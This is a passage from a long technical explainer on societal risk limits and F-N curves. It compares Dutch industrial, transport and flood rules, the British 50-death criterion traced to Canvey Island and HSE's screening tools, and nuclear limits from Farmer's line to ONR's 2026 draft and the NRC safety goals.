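Van Xanten and colleagues traced the Dutch frequency to three studies from 1969 to 1975, mostly of steam vessels. The Rijnmond study then cut the figure at least tenfold without a thorough argument. The result was 0.7 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, while HSE used 10⁻⁵ for fixed installations in Britain, which is 40 to 140 times higher. An F-N curve rises in proportion to the frequencies used to calculate it. If BLEVEs dominated a site's curve and the curve reached a tenth of the reference value, using the British figure would raise it to at least four times the reference value.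 Ale, who worked on the policy for decades, recalls that experts negotiated some of the basic frequencies in an afternoon.

At least one assumption made the risk look larger. Under the Dutch formula for deaths from heat, the area where more than half of people would die extended 200 metres from a large tanker, compared with 130 metres under HSE's formula. But there is no reason to expect errors in opposite directions to cancel out.

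The council's main complaint was that the calculation gives little information about how to make a site safer. It uses the same failure frequencies for a chemical plant with expert staff as for a filling station, and those frequencies assume no corrosion, human error or collision. An operator who improves inspection or training therefore gets the same curve. The method also assumes that everyone escapes the heat within 20 seconds, including schoolchildren and nursing home residents.

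According to Ale, the original 1984 version of the software modelled individual vessels and ten-metre lengths of pipe so that analysts could see which equipment caused the most risk and choose measures to match. Much of this was lost when the government fixed the inputs so that everyone would get the same answer. Van Xanten and colleagues criticise the prescribed method but still consider risk analysis valuable. Uijt de Haag and colleagues agree that it is hard to get credit for preventive measures. The law let operators propose a better model, but only two had asked to in five years.

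### Roads, railways and pipelines

Analysts apply the transport line to the worst kilometre of a route, the stretch with the highest societal risk near the planned development.

RIVM's *Reference Manual Bevt Risk Assessment* (2023) sets out when authorities had to justify societal risk for roads, railways and waterways under the rules before 2024. Within 200 metres of a route, they had to examine alternatives and measures whenever the risk was above the reference value. Below that value, they had to do this only if the risk was more than 10% of the reference value and the plan raised it by more than 10%. For example, a housing plan that raised the risk from 50% to 60% of the reference value needed this full justification, but one that raised it from 5% to 9% did not.

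The government also limits dangerous goods traffic on the main routes. Each route has a risk ceiling, a maximum individual risk at a line beside the route that applies however much the traffic grows. Because the ceiling limits only individual risk, societal risk can rise without breaching it if more people move in along the route.

### Attention areas since 2024

The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, kept the individual limit but no longer requires authorities to calculate an F-N curve for societal risk in every case. They must still take into account the probability that an accident kills ten or more people, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explains. They can do this by using "attention areas", asking the operator for a calculation, or making one themselves.

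An attention area is the zone around a hazardous site where an accident could kill people even if they are indoors. There are three kinds:

- The fire area extends to where the heat from a burning pool or jet falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre.
- The explosion area extends to where the heat from a BLEVE falls to 35 kilowatts per square metre, or the pressure from another explosion falls to 10 kilopascals.
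- The toxic cloud area extends to where the gas would no longer kill people inside a building. For building plans it stops at 1,500 metres.

Main transport routes instead have fixed distances of 30 metres for fire and 200 metres for explosions. The draft decree of 2026 would add a 300-metre distance for toxic clouds, which already counts as law under Rotterdam's rule.

The Act does not ban building in these areas. Post (2023) lists three ways a municipality's plan can meet the duty: it can keep buildings out, require measures that protect people, or limit the number of people present. The municipality can also designate a fire or explosion area as a zone where new buildings must meet extra construction rules. It must do so for buildings whose occupants cannot easily escape by themselves.

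In its explanation of the draft decree, the ministry contrasts attention areas with the old approach, which expressed safety as an abstract curve from a complex calculation. Attention areas bring safety into the discussion earlier, while planners can still change the design. They also make room for measures that have no effect on a calculated F-N curve, such as turning a building so that its exits face away from the hazard. This answers part of the Hazardous Substances Council's criticism. But the boundary of an attention area depends on heat, pressure or dose, not on how often the accident happens, so a plant that made its worst accident ten times rarer would keep the same attention area.

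Perhaps for this reason, local authorities still use the F-N line. South Holland's older policy rules only referred to national law for the reference value, while the new rules define it themselves (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*). The province requires a calculation only where a development could plausibly exceed the line (Provincie Zuid-Holland, *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18*, 2024).

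Under Rotterdam's rule, published in February 2026, how thoroughly planners must justify new buildings depends on whether the societal risk is above or below the line. Below the line, a standard justification is enough, covering distance from the hazard, the number of people and the advice of the regional emergency services. Above it, planners must also show why the development cannot go elsewhere, compare designs with a lower societal risk, and consider measures at the hazardous site.

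If a site exceeds the line, its operator must have the risk recalculated with extra safety measures included. If the result still exceeds the line, the authority decides whether the risk is acceptable. It does not require an existing site to get below the line if the operator uses the best available techniques, but it aims to prevent any further increase in risk. No calculation is needed where the area within reach of an accident has at most five people per hectare. In designated industrial zones, which cover much of the port, new buildings require advice from the emergency services but no justification of societal risk.

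The line can also give odd results in its new role. Den Breejen (2025), in *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, reports that a growing number of municipalities use the level of societal risk to decide whether new buildings need fire or blast protection. Before 2024 they looked more at how much a plan increased that risk. Along a railway, the calculation covers a kilometre on either side of the plan, about 52 hectares, but a small housing plan takes up only one or two. An existing building 500 metres down the track can push the risk above the line, and the new homes then need expensive walls and windows that the existing building does not have. Den Breejen, a consultant who advises on such plans, has seen this happen even to a new building shielded by an existing one. He considers the line a useful guide for large developments, which contribute more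 to the total risk.

### Floods

Before the government revised its flood standards, it commissioned research on whether to use the industrial approach for dikes as well. The flood study sets out three options. The government could use F-N curves only to see where the risk was greatest, adopt a reference value as it had for industry, or set a legal limit and derive from it a maximum flood probability for each dike ring. A legal limit would have bound the government itself, since it is responsible for the main flood defences.

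Flood risk in the dike rings was far above the industrial line. For each ring, the study calculated the lowest line of slope 2 that the ring's F-N curve would not cross. In the eight rings with the highest societal risk, C was at least 27, which is 27,000 times the value for a factory. A limit line for floods would have had to be higher than the industrial one, because far more people live in a dike ring than around a factory.

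A slope of 2 would also have made it important to know which areas flood together. Suppose that two dike rings each have a flood probability P and that a flood in either kills N people. If they never flood in the same storm, the frequency of N or more deaths is 2P, and meeting a line of slope 2 requires C = 2PN². If they always flood together, the frequency of 2N deaths is P, and the line requires C = 4PN². Expected deaths are the same in both cases, and a line of slope 1 would require the same C for both.

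The curves were more informative about safety measures than those for chemical plants. For the dike ring of South Holland, the researchers estimated the effect of three measures. Stronger dikes that made floods ten times rarer would lower the whole curve by a factor of ten. Inner dikes that halved the number of deaths would shift the curve to the left. Against a limit line of slope 2, this is equivalent to making floods four times rarer. Better evacuation would do little about the worst floods, because an evacuation can always fail.

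The flood standards that took effect in January 2017 set a maximum flood probability for each stretch of dike and contain no F-N limit line. By 2050, nobody who lives behind the main defences should face an individual risk from flooding above 10⁻⁵ a year, with evacuation taken into account. This is ten times both the limit for industrial sites and the limit a government committee proposed for floods in 2008. Some stretches must meet a stricter standard because a flood there could kill large groups of people, cause great economic damage or disable vital infrastructure.

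## The British criterion of fifty deaths once in 5,000 years

Britain's main limit on societal risk from industrial sites is a single point on the F-N graph. In its 2001 document, HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. The invented plant from the earlier sections is well within this limit because only its largest accident kills that many people, and that accident has a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year, one 2,000th of the limit.

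The criterion applies to one "major industrial activity" at a time, such as all the chemical units that one company controls on a site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It also said that its numerical criteria were guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and that sites need not meet them in all circumstances.

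### Canvey Island

The criterion goes back to a dispute about Canvey Island, on the Thames. In the early 1970s two oil companies, Occidental and United Refineries, had planning permission for new refineries in the area. Occidental began building in 1972 and stopped the next year, while United had not started, according to GlobalSpec's page on *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, an engineering handbook. A public inquiry considered whether to revoke United's permission. After it reported, ministers asked in 1976 for a study of the risks from existing and proposed installations, according to Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament.

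HSE published the study in June 1978. It estimated that the existing installations exposed an individual to a risk of death of 530 in a million a year, which improvements could reduce to 130 in a million, according to *Risques inherents aux differentes sources d'energie*, an article in the bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In his *1978 Speech on Canvey Island*, the minister Guy Barnett said the suggested improvements included emptying a pipeline of liquefied petroleum gas and raising the capacity of the walls around tanks of flammable liquid.

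The local member of Parliament, Sir Bernard Braine, said in a debate (Hansard, 1979) that 33,000 of his constituents faced unacceptable risks, and that the study had dealt far too lightly with ships carrying dangerous cargoes. Other critics questioned the study's method and the size of the risks. HSE commissioned a second report, published in 1981, which revised the method and found somewhat lower risks.

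According to the 1992 edition of HSE's nuclear document, the improvements reduced the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about one in 5,000 a year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The British criterion is therefore based on a political decision about one group of sites, most of which already existed.

### How 1,500 deaths became 50

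HSE's director, John Rimington, said the Canvey accident would kill 1,500 people, as Connor reported in *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*. But when HSE and its advisers based limits on Canvey, they kept the accident's frequency and lowered the number of deaths.

| Origin of the figure | Deaths | Frequency (per year) | Line of slope 1 through this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvey after improvements | 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.3/N |
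| Study of dangerous goods transport, 1991 | 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.1/N |
| HSE's criterion, 2001 | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01/N |

In its 1991 study, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances started from the second Canvey report and chose a slope of 1, with no adjustment for scale aversion. Ten years later HSE cited Canvey and the committee in support of its own criterion, but where it set out that criterion, it did not explain why it had replaced 500 deaths with 50.

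The change makes a large difference. On the line 0.01/N, the limit for 1,500 deaths is one in 150,000 a year, so Canvey after the improvements would have exceeded it thirtyfold. Whatever slope is assumed, the sites that ministers judged just tolerable were at or above the 2001 limit that HSE derived from them. An accident that kills 1,500 people also counts as one that kills 50 or more, so the frequency of 50 or more deaths at Canvey was at least one in 5,000 a year.

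The committee also used Canvey to judge the risk at other ports and in the country as a whole. It applied the line 0.1/N to any one community, however much dangerous cargo passed through. It set a "scrutiny level" for each port by multiplying Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous goods by the tonnage that port handled. A port that handled half as much as Canvey would attract special study at half of Canvey's risk, even though that risk was tolerable. The committee calculated a national scrutiny level in the same way, but it could not agree on whether a national total above that level would be intolerable.

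### Limits for one person

HSE set its limits on individual risk by comparing them with risks that people already run. In the 1992 document, HSE justified the workers' limit of one in 1,000 a year as the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. The public limit of one in 10,000 a year happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident, and the lower boundary of one in a million a year was about the risk of being electrocuted at home.

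The first Canvey study predicted a risk of 130 in a million after improvements, which would have exceeded the public limit of 100 in a million. But such cases are unusual, and HSE wrote in 2001 that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work in construction was about one in 21,000, far below the workers' limit. HSE thought societal concerns often mattered more. Domestic gas accidents killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which is inside the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords endangered tenants by skipping cheap safety checks.

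HSE uses stricter numbers when it advises on new housing near a hazardous site. It advises against most significant developments where the individual risk is above 10 in a million a year, and does not object on safety grounds where the risk is below one in a million. Between the two, it considers the size of the development and how vulnerable the residents would be. HSE is stricter about new housing because refusing permission for it costs relatively little, whereas making an existing site safer can be expensive.

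The planning figures also refer to a different kind of harm. They give the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" of heat, blast or toxic gas, which could kill susceptible people and would cause severe distress or injury to most others.

This advice considers the people who would use a new building but not those who already live around the site (O'Donnell, 2009, *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*). By 1992 HSE had assessed more than 5,000 developments over 15 years. Each added very little to the national risk, but HSE recognised that together they would eventually add a significant amount if nobody controlled them.

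### From one point to a test for a whole site

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999 (COMAH) require the operators of the largest chemical sites to send the regulator a safety report. HSE's inspectors needed a way to judge societal risk in these reports, and the 50-death criterion was not enough because it set only one point on a graph. A site that could kill 40 people every ten years would meet the criterion, because none of its accidents would kill 50.

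In its guidance for inspectors, HSE therefore assumed a line of slope 1 through the point, which is 0.01/N. It then expressed the upper and lower boundaries of the tolerable region as potential loss of life, with values of 75,000 and 520. These cannot be deaths per year. They make sense as expected deaths per million years, and the sums from the section on limit lines reproduce them:

- A site whose F-N curve follows 0.01/N up to 1,000 deaths has 7.49 × 0.01 expected deaths a year, or about 75,000 per million years.
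- A site whose curve follows 10⁻⁴/N up to 100 deaths has 5.19 × 10⁻⁴ expected deaths a year, or about 520 per million years.

This is a reconstruction, including the end points of 1,000 and 100 deaths. These end points would explain why the upper boundary is 144 times the lower one, although HSE described them as two orders of magnitude apart. The upper line is 100 times higher and also extends to larger accidents. The lower line is the one below which the 1991 transport study treated risks as negligible. HSE had therefore made the upper line ten times stricter and left the lower one unchanged.

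The invented plant, with 630 expected deaths per million years, is just inside the tolerable region.

A limit on total expected deaths can give a different result from the 50-death criterion. Suppose a site has only one possible accident, which kills 50 people once in 1,000 years. The site's expected deaths are 50,000 per million years, which is below the upper boundary, but the accident is five times as frequent as the criterion allows.

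### The risk integral

A full quantitative risk analysis takes time and expertise, and HSE found that operators were reluctant to pay for one. It therefore developed a screening tool called ARICOMAH, which needs only the number of deaths in the site's worst accident and its frequency. The tool assumes that the F-N curve has a slope of 1, so these two numbers determine the rest of the curve. HSE believed that past accidents supported this assumption.

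The result can be rough. The invented plant's worst accident kills 300 people with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ per year, which gives the curve 3 × 10⁻⁵/N and about 190 expected deaths per million years. The true figure is 630, because the plant's smaller accidents are more frequent than the assumed slope implies. *Development of an intermediate societal risk methodology* describes research that HSE commissioned in 2003 into a tool with better resolution that would still take less work than a full curve. HSE guidance later recommended QuickFN, a tool of this kind, for common substances such as chlorine.

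Inspectors used the tools to decide how detailed an operator's risk assessment should be and how far the cost of a safety measure could exceed its benefit before they would excuse the operator from taking it. Both tools calculated expected deaths and a second score, the risk integral:

risk integral = sum of f × Nᵃ over all accidents

Here f is the frequency of an accident that kills N people. If a is 1, the integral equals expected deaths, and if a is larger, it includes scale aversion. HSE put the boundaries at about 500,000 and 2,000. An exponent of 1.4 fits these values, giving about 520,000 and 1,900 for the two reconstructed curves above. With that exponent, an accident that kills 100 people counts as much as 631 accidents that kill one person each. The invented plant's largest accident accounts for 15% of its risk integral but only 5% of its expected deaths.

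HSE later told inspectors to base their judgements on expected deaths, because research had questioned the use of scale aversion. O'Donnell also points out that, with an exponent above 1, developers could get a different decision by "salami slicing", or splitting a project into parts. If a regulator scored each development separately, a development that put 100 people within reach of an accident would score 631 for that accident. Ten developments of 10 people each would score only about 25 apiece, or 251 in total.

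### The sites above the criterion

HSE learned from the safety reports how likely accidents were, how far their effects would reach and how many people they could harm. Between 2001 and 2004 it used this information to estimate societal risk around every COMAH site. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded the 50-death criterion. HSE's *Progress with societal risk around onshore, non-nuclear major hazards* (2009) estimated that about 55 sites were likely to need new policies.

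In April 2007 the government asked the public what to do about this. In the news release *Views sought on societal risk* (2007), HSE stressed that the risks to individuals were no higher than before, and argued that the public could expect regulators to use the new information in decisions about sites and the land around them. The explosion and fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in December 2005 had also drawn attention to development near such sites, and the board that investigated it later endorsed HSE's work on societal risk.

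The consultation received 94 responses, which HSE summarised in *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*. Respondents strongly supported the principle:

| Question | Number who answered | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Should the control of major hazard sites use assessments of societal risk? | 76 | 97% |
| Should operators consider it when choosing safety measures? | 77 | 91% |
| Should planning authorities consider it in their decisions? | 77 | 96% |
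| Should HSE give advice on it for individual developments? | 74 | 89% |
| Should parties share the cost of countering the risk from new development? | 68 | 60% |

Respondents were less sure how to apply it. Some companies thought it unfair to make them pay for a rise in risk that planners and developers had caused by allowing more people to live nearby. Most respondents wanted whoever increased the risk to pay for the extra measures. A few doubted that HSE's method was precise enough for decisions about a particular site, and some asked whether the calculation should include scale aversion at all.

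Ministers agreed that HSE should work on implementation. HSE set up one advisory group for technical questions and another for planning authorities, and began trials in three local authority areas with seven major hazard sites. The trials estimated societal risk for the existing population and for the population that local development plans would bring.

O'Donnell describes the methods HSE was considering. One compared a site's F-N curve with three lines, none of which explicitly included scale aversion. The lines divided the graph into four bands, from "broadly acceptable" to "serious concern or intolerable", and HSE would advise firmly against development if the curve was well above the top line. Another method mapped the expected deaths in each hectare. More than 0.01 expected deaths a year in one hectare would suggest that further development there was inadvisable.

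Even with an agreed method, deciding what to include in it would have been difficult. In its planning calculations, HSE must assume that each site holds the full quantity of dangerous substances it is legally permitted to hold. A company that stores much less can therefore restrict building nearby, but may want to keep the flexibility to store more. HSE also considered it outside its role to weigh a site's economic benefits, so planning authorities would have had to do this with guidance from another department.

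HSE planned to finish the trials in autumn 2009 and, if other government departments agreed, to apply the results to both planning and site safety in 2010/11.

### A limit that HSE did not enforce

HSE's guidance for COMAH inspectors made the criterion much weaker in practice. Under this guidance, HSE would not force an operator to reduce a risk that was a problem only because of the number of people an accident could kill. It asked operators to take low-cost or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and expected larger improvements when old plant reached the end of its life. HSE labelled the top region of its societal risk diagram "uncomfortable" rather than "intolerable", the label used on the equivalent diagram for individual risk.

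This fits poorly with the companion guidance, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, in which HSE told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately. If a safety measure was reasonably practicable on either basis, the operator had to take it. Under the enforcement policy, however, an operator whose only problem was societal risk could decline to take the measure.

The policy was still in the COMAH guidance when HSE withdrew that guidance. HSE has marked both documents as withdrawn and last updated them on 30 January 2026, without naming a replacement for either. Its index of *HID Semi Permanent Circulars* lists both without marking them as withdrawn, while its *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* refers operators to a general explanation of ALARP. The withdrawal did not abolish the 50-death criterion, because that criterion comes from the 2001 document.

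More detailed guidance is due from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum, where companies and regulators work together. Trade associations asked HSE in 2020 to clarify what it expected from risk assessments, and work on a joint guideline began in 2021. Neilson and Nicholls outline the method in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*. The operator draws a cumulative F-N curve for the whole site and uses HSE's criteria to decide whether the societal risk is tolerable. If it is, the operator then compares the costs and benefits of further measures.

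Neilson and Nicholls also note that companies often treat the 2001 document as guidance for industry, although HSE wrote it to explain its own decisions. A consultancy that helped develop the new CDOIF guideline reported in Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* that the guideline was out for consultation. The consultancy expected it to appear later in 2026 and regulators to hold operators to it after that.

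## Societal risk limits for nuclear plants

F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit line for reactor accidents in 1967, a decade before HSE studied Canvey Island. Designers at the time usually chose a "maximum credible accident", showed that the plant could withstand it, and ignored anything worse. Farmer objected that there was no logical boundary between credible and incredible accidents. He wanted designers to consider the whole range of accidents and make the worse ones rarer.

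### Farmer's line

Farmer's graph plotted the yearly frequency of an accident against the amount of iodine-131 it would release. Iodine-131 escapes easily from damaged fuel and collects in the thyroid gland. Any accident above the graph's limit line was too frequent for its size. The line had a slope of about 1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. Farmer chose a slope above 1 because he considered large releases less acceptable.

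Farmer measured the release instead of the deaths because designers have more control over it. The number of deaths also depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. Beattie (1975) calculated the highest risk to any member of the public from a reactor that met Farmer's limit, and suggested that this risk would be negligible.

Farmer's line applied to each accident separately, so unlike a limit on an F-N curve, it did not restrict the combined frequency of accidents. Lindell warned in *Critical views on the application of some methods for evaluating accident probabilities* that people sometimes mistook such boundary lines for probability distributions.

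At the symposium where Farmer presented his proposal, Adams and Stone of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board argued for a limit on individual risk alone. They suggested 10⁻⁵ a year, which was smaller than the differences in death rates between parts of the United Kingdom. They rejected a limit on total casualties because uncertainty about the size of a release would outweigh any difference between sites.

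### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the deaths that reactor accidents could cause and plotted them on F-N graphs. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work. His team used event trees, which start from a failure such as a broken pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. To estimate how often a system would fail, they used fault trees, which trace the failure back to faulty components and human errors.

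The team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would harm few people. It estimated that 100 reactors together would cause an accident with 100 or more deaths about once in 100,000 years, roughly as often as meteorites would kill that many people. Aircraft crashes killed 100 or more people about once every two years.

The comparison was misleading in two ways. It set a figure for aircraft based on experience against a figure for reactors based on a model. The summary's graphs of deaths also showed only early deaths from reactor accidents. The study estimated that the worst accident it considered, which had a frequency of one in a billion per reactor-year, would cause about 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 later deaths from cancer. The graphs therefore left out more than 90% of the deaths from that accident.

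Rasmussen's team put the uncertainty at a factor of five in either direction for frequencies and a factor of four for consequences. The NRC later asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group supported the use of event trees and fault trees, but it could not tell whether the estimated frequencies were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

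Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns, so the accident improved the reputation of its method, though not of its estimates of total risk.

Errors in the totals matter less when comparing reactors with aircraft than when testing a plant against a limit. The study's figures for aircraft and reactors differed by a factor of 50,000, so reactor accidents would still have been much rarer even if the reactor estimate had been a hundred times too low. But a plant whose estimated risk is half the limit would exceed it if the true risk were more than twice the estimate.

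### The British rule for 100 deaths

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, uses two frequencies for accidents that kill 100 or more people. The upper one, the "basic safety level", is 10⁻⁵ a year (once in 100,000 years), and the lower one is 10⁻⁷ a year (once in 10 million years). Both apply to all the accidents on a site together and cover "immediate or eventual" deaths from radiation.

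ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), a guide for inspectors, traces its numerical levels to arguments at public inquiries and to government policy on the risks of different activities. It explains that a separate test for societal risk is prudent because an analysis of the dose to one person may miss accidents that affect a wide area.

Like HSE's 50-death criterion for chemical sites, the rule sets a single number of deaths and has no slope. The same limit applies to a site that could kill 100 people and one that could kill 10,000. The guide partly makes up for this by advising inspectors that 1,000 deaths are less acceptable than 100 at the same frequency. It also warns them not to overlook an accident that would kill 99.

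### Counting cancers that appear years later

Analysts estimate late deaths from the radiation dose, which they measure in sieverts. For relatively low doses, ONR's guide uses a fatal cancer risk of 5.5% per sievert, averaged over the whole population. A dose of one millisievert (mSv), a thousandth of a sievert, therefore gives a person a fatal cancer risk of 5.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 18,000. If an accident exposed 1.8 million people to 1 mSv each, the estimate would be about 100 deaths.

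Nobody could identify these 100 people. Roughly a quarter of the 1.8 million would die of cancer anyway, and the extra deaths would be far too few to show up in health statistics. The calculation assumes that risk stays proportional to dose at levels much lower than those in most of the studies behind the 5.5% figure.

High doses require a different calculation because they can kill within weeks. A whole-body dose above several grays (the unit of absorbed radiation) is likely to be fatal, so the risk of death is about the same as the frequency of the accident.

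The total also depends on where and when the analyst stops counting. Under the principles the 2024 guide refers to, analysts count deaths in the whole UK population from doses received over 100 years. If the wind carried the release to Ireland or France, people who died there would not count towards the 100 deaths. The analyst may allow for evacuation, sheltering and bans on contaminated food if the operator can justify assuming them. Food may be the main source of long-term exposure, so assuming a ban can greatly change the result.

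ONR's guide lists typical uncertainties for each step in calculating the risk to someone outside the site. For iodine-131 from a large pipe break in a reactor, the amount released is uncertain by a factor of 5 to 50, its spread through the air by a factor of 10, and the risk per sievert by a factor of 3. If the errors in all the steps are independent, they combine to a factor of roughly 25 to 270 in either direction. Some of these errors would average out over a whole population, but an error in the amount released would not. An accident with a best estimate of 20 deaths could therefore cause well over 100, the threshold. In the guide, ONR advises operators not to rely heavily on absolute estimates of risk that lack empirical support.

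The weather creates a further difficulty, because the same release can kill very different numbers of people on different days. Suppose that a release has a frequency of 10⁻⁶ a year and would kill 100 or more people in 30% of weather conditions. The guide describes two ways to treat it:

- The analyst can count the whole frequency if at least half of the outcomes are above 100 deaths, and otherwise count nothing. This release then contributes nothing.
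- The analyst can count only the outcomes above 100 deaths. This release then contributes 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, three times the lower level.

The second way is more precise, but it can exaggerate small differences. The guide gives an example of two accidents that most often kill about 60 and 70 people. Only their rare worst outcomes reach 100 deaths, and the frequencies of those outcomes differ more than tenfold. For two accidents that typically kill 600 and 700 people, the frequencies of 100 or more deaths are almost the same.

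### A reactor design against the rule

The French companies AREVA and EDF applied the rule to the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor, when they sought British approval for the design. In AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report, the analysis has three stages:

1. Engineers estimate how often the core would be damaged.
2. They estimate how the containment building would respond, and group the resulting releases into categories by the type and amount of radioactivity.
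3. They estimate the effects outside the site.

The third stage normally needs data on the local population and weather, but the companies had not yet tied the design to a site. They used earlier studies of British nuclear sites, took the results for the site with the most deaths, and worked out how large a release would kill 100 people. They then assumed that a release could kill more than 100 people if it exceeded any of these limits:

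- 0.1% of the core's iodine;
- 0.01% of its caesium;
- 0.001% of its ruthenium, together with 0.0001% of either its lanthanides or its cerium group.

Most of the deaths would be what the companies call "statistical deaths", the sum of very small risks to very large numbers of people. Releases above the limits had a combined frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁸ per reactor-year, about 95% of which came from core damage followed by containment failure.

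Britain also limits the frequency of accidents that would give a person outside the site a dose in a given range. Like Farmer's line, these limits are stricter for worse accidents, but the allowed frequency falls only tenfold when the dose rises tenfold. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012) compares the EPR with both kinds of limit in a separate chapter.

| Consequence | EPR's estimated frequency (per year) | British lower level (per year) | Times below the lower level |
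|---|---|---|---|
| Dose of 0.1–1 mSv | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 7 |
| Dose of 1–10 mSv | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 77 |
| Dose of 10–100 mSv | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 83 |
| Dose of 100–1,000 mSv | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 67 |
| Dose above 1,000 mSv | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 12 |
| 100 or more deaths | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 |

The last two rows of the table refer to the same accidents. The societal limit for these accidents is ten times stricter than the dose limit, and it is the only limit in the table that the EPR comes close to exceeding.

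AREVA and EDF regard their estimate as pessimistic because they used the worst site and because some of the releases they included might kill only a few tens of people. But the estimate left out some hazards, including earthquakes, which a separate study of safety margins dealt with. It did cover fires, floods inside the plant, accidental aircraft crashes and some other hazards. An extra frequency of only 2 × 10⁻⁸ a year would raise the total to the lower level. The companies call the result approximate and promise a more detailed analysis for each actual site.

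The British rule also applies to a whole site, whereas the companies' figure is for one reactor. Hinkley Point C in Somerset will have two EPRs. If their accidents were independent, the site's frequency would be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is above the lower level but only about one-sixtieth of the upper one.

### The 2026 draft

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft issued in July, keeps both frequencies for 100 or more deaths. It calls the rule a "risk indicator" instead of a "target" and renames the lower level from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level".

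The new names reflect how ONR wants inspectors to use the numbers. Inspectors should not ask for further improvements if a site's risk is credibly below the lower level. ONR (2026) stresses in its consultation document that the lower levels are not targets for operators. AREVA and EDF had treated them as targets, adopting 10⁻⁷ as a design objective for the EPR. ONR also proposes to raise several of its lower levels for radiation doses fivefold or tenfold, but not the one for societal risk.

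The framework has no legal status, and operators must reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable even where risks are already below the lower level, but ONR will not normally check whether they could do more there. Operators of sites above the upper level should expect close attention. An older plant above that level may continue to run only if its operator shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term. Inspectors should also look for a longer-term plan to reduce the risk.

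ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future*, 2026), but the risk framework may change again soon afterwards. In 2025 a government taskforce recommended that ministers, not individual regulators, define what level of risk is tolerable (NEI Magazine). In March 2026 ministers responded by promising an independent panel on how the nuclear sector interprets tolerable risk (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, 2026).

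The panel was due to report by June 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*. The government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which would affect how much operators must spend on safety under the ALARP duty. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the government's clarification of risk definitions was more than 90 days late at the end of September. ONR intends to update its framework when it receives the panel's findings.

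The UK government is also revising its criterion for the population around reactors so that more sites qualify, which could affect societal risk more directly. If this allows reactors closer to towns, an accident could kill more people through high radiation doses. The number of late cancers would probably change less, because many of them would come from low doses spread over a much larger area.

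### The Dutch rule

Under the Dutch limit for nuclear plants, an accident that kills at least 10 people must have a frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year. For N times as many deaths, the limit is N² times lower, so an accident that kills at least 100 people must have a frequency below 10⁻⁷ a year.

This is the same line as the one for Dutch industrial sites. If n is the actual number of deaths, then n = 10N, so N = n/10. Substituting this into the formula gives:

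10⁻⁵/(n/10)² = 10⁻⁵ × 100/n² = 10⁻³/n²

At 100 deaths, N is 10 and the limit is 10⁻⁷ a year.

The Dutch limit for 100 deaths is numerically the same as Britain's lower level, but it covers only acute deaths, those within a few weeks of the accident. An accident that gave 1.8 million people 1 mSv each would count as 100 deaths in Britain and none in the Netherlands. The EPR's frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁸ is of little use for a Dutch assessment, because most of the deaths counted in it are from late cancers.

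### American limits on individual risk

The NRC set its safety goals in a policy statement in 1986. One of its two general goals was about society as a whole. It stated that the risk from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than the risk from other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. But the NRC did not turn this goal into an F-N limit line. It set two numerical health objectives, both of which are averages for individuals:

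- For people within a mile of the site boundary, the average risk of an early death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. This works out at about 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year.
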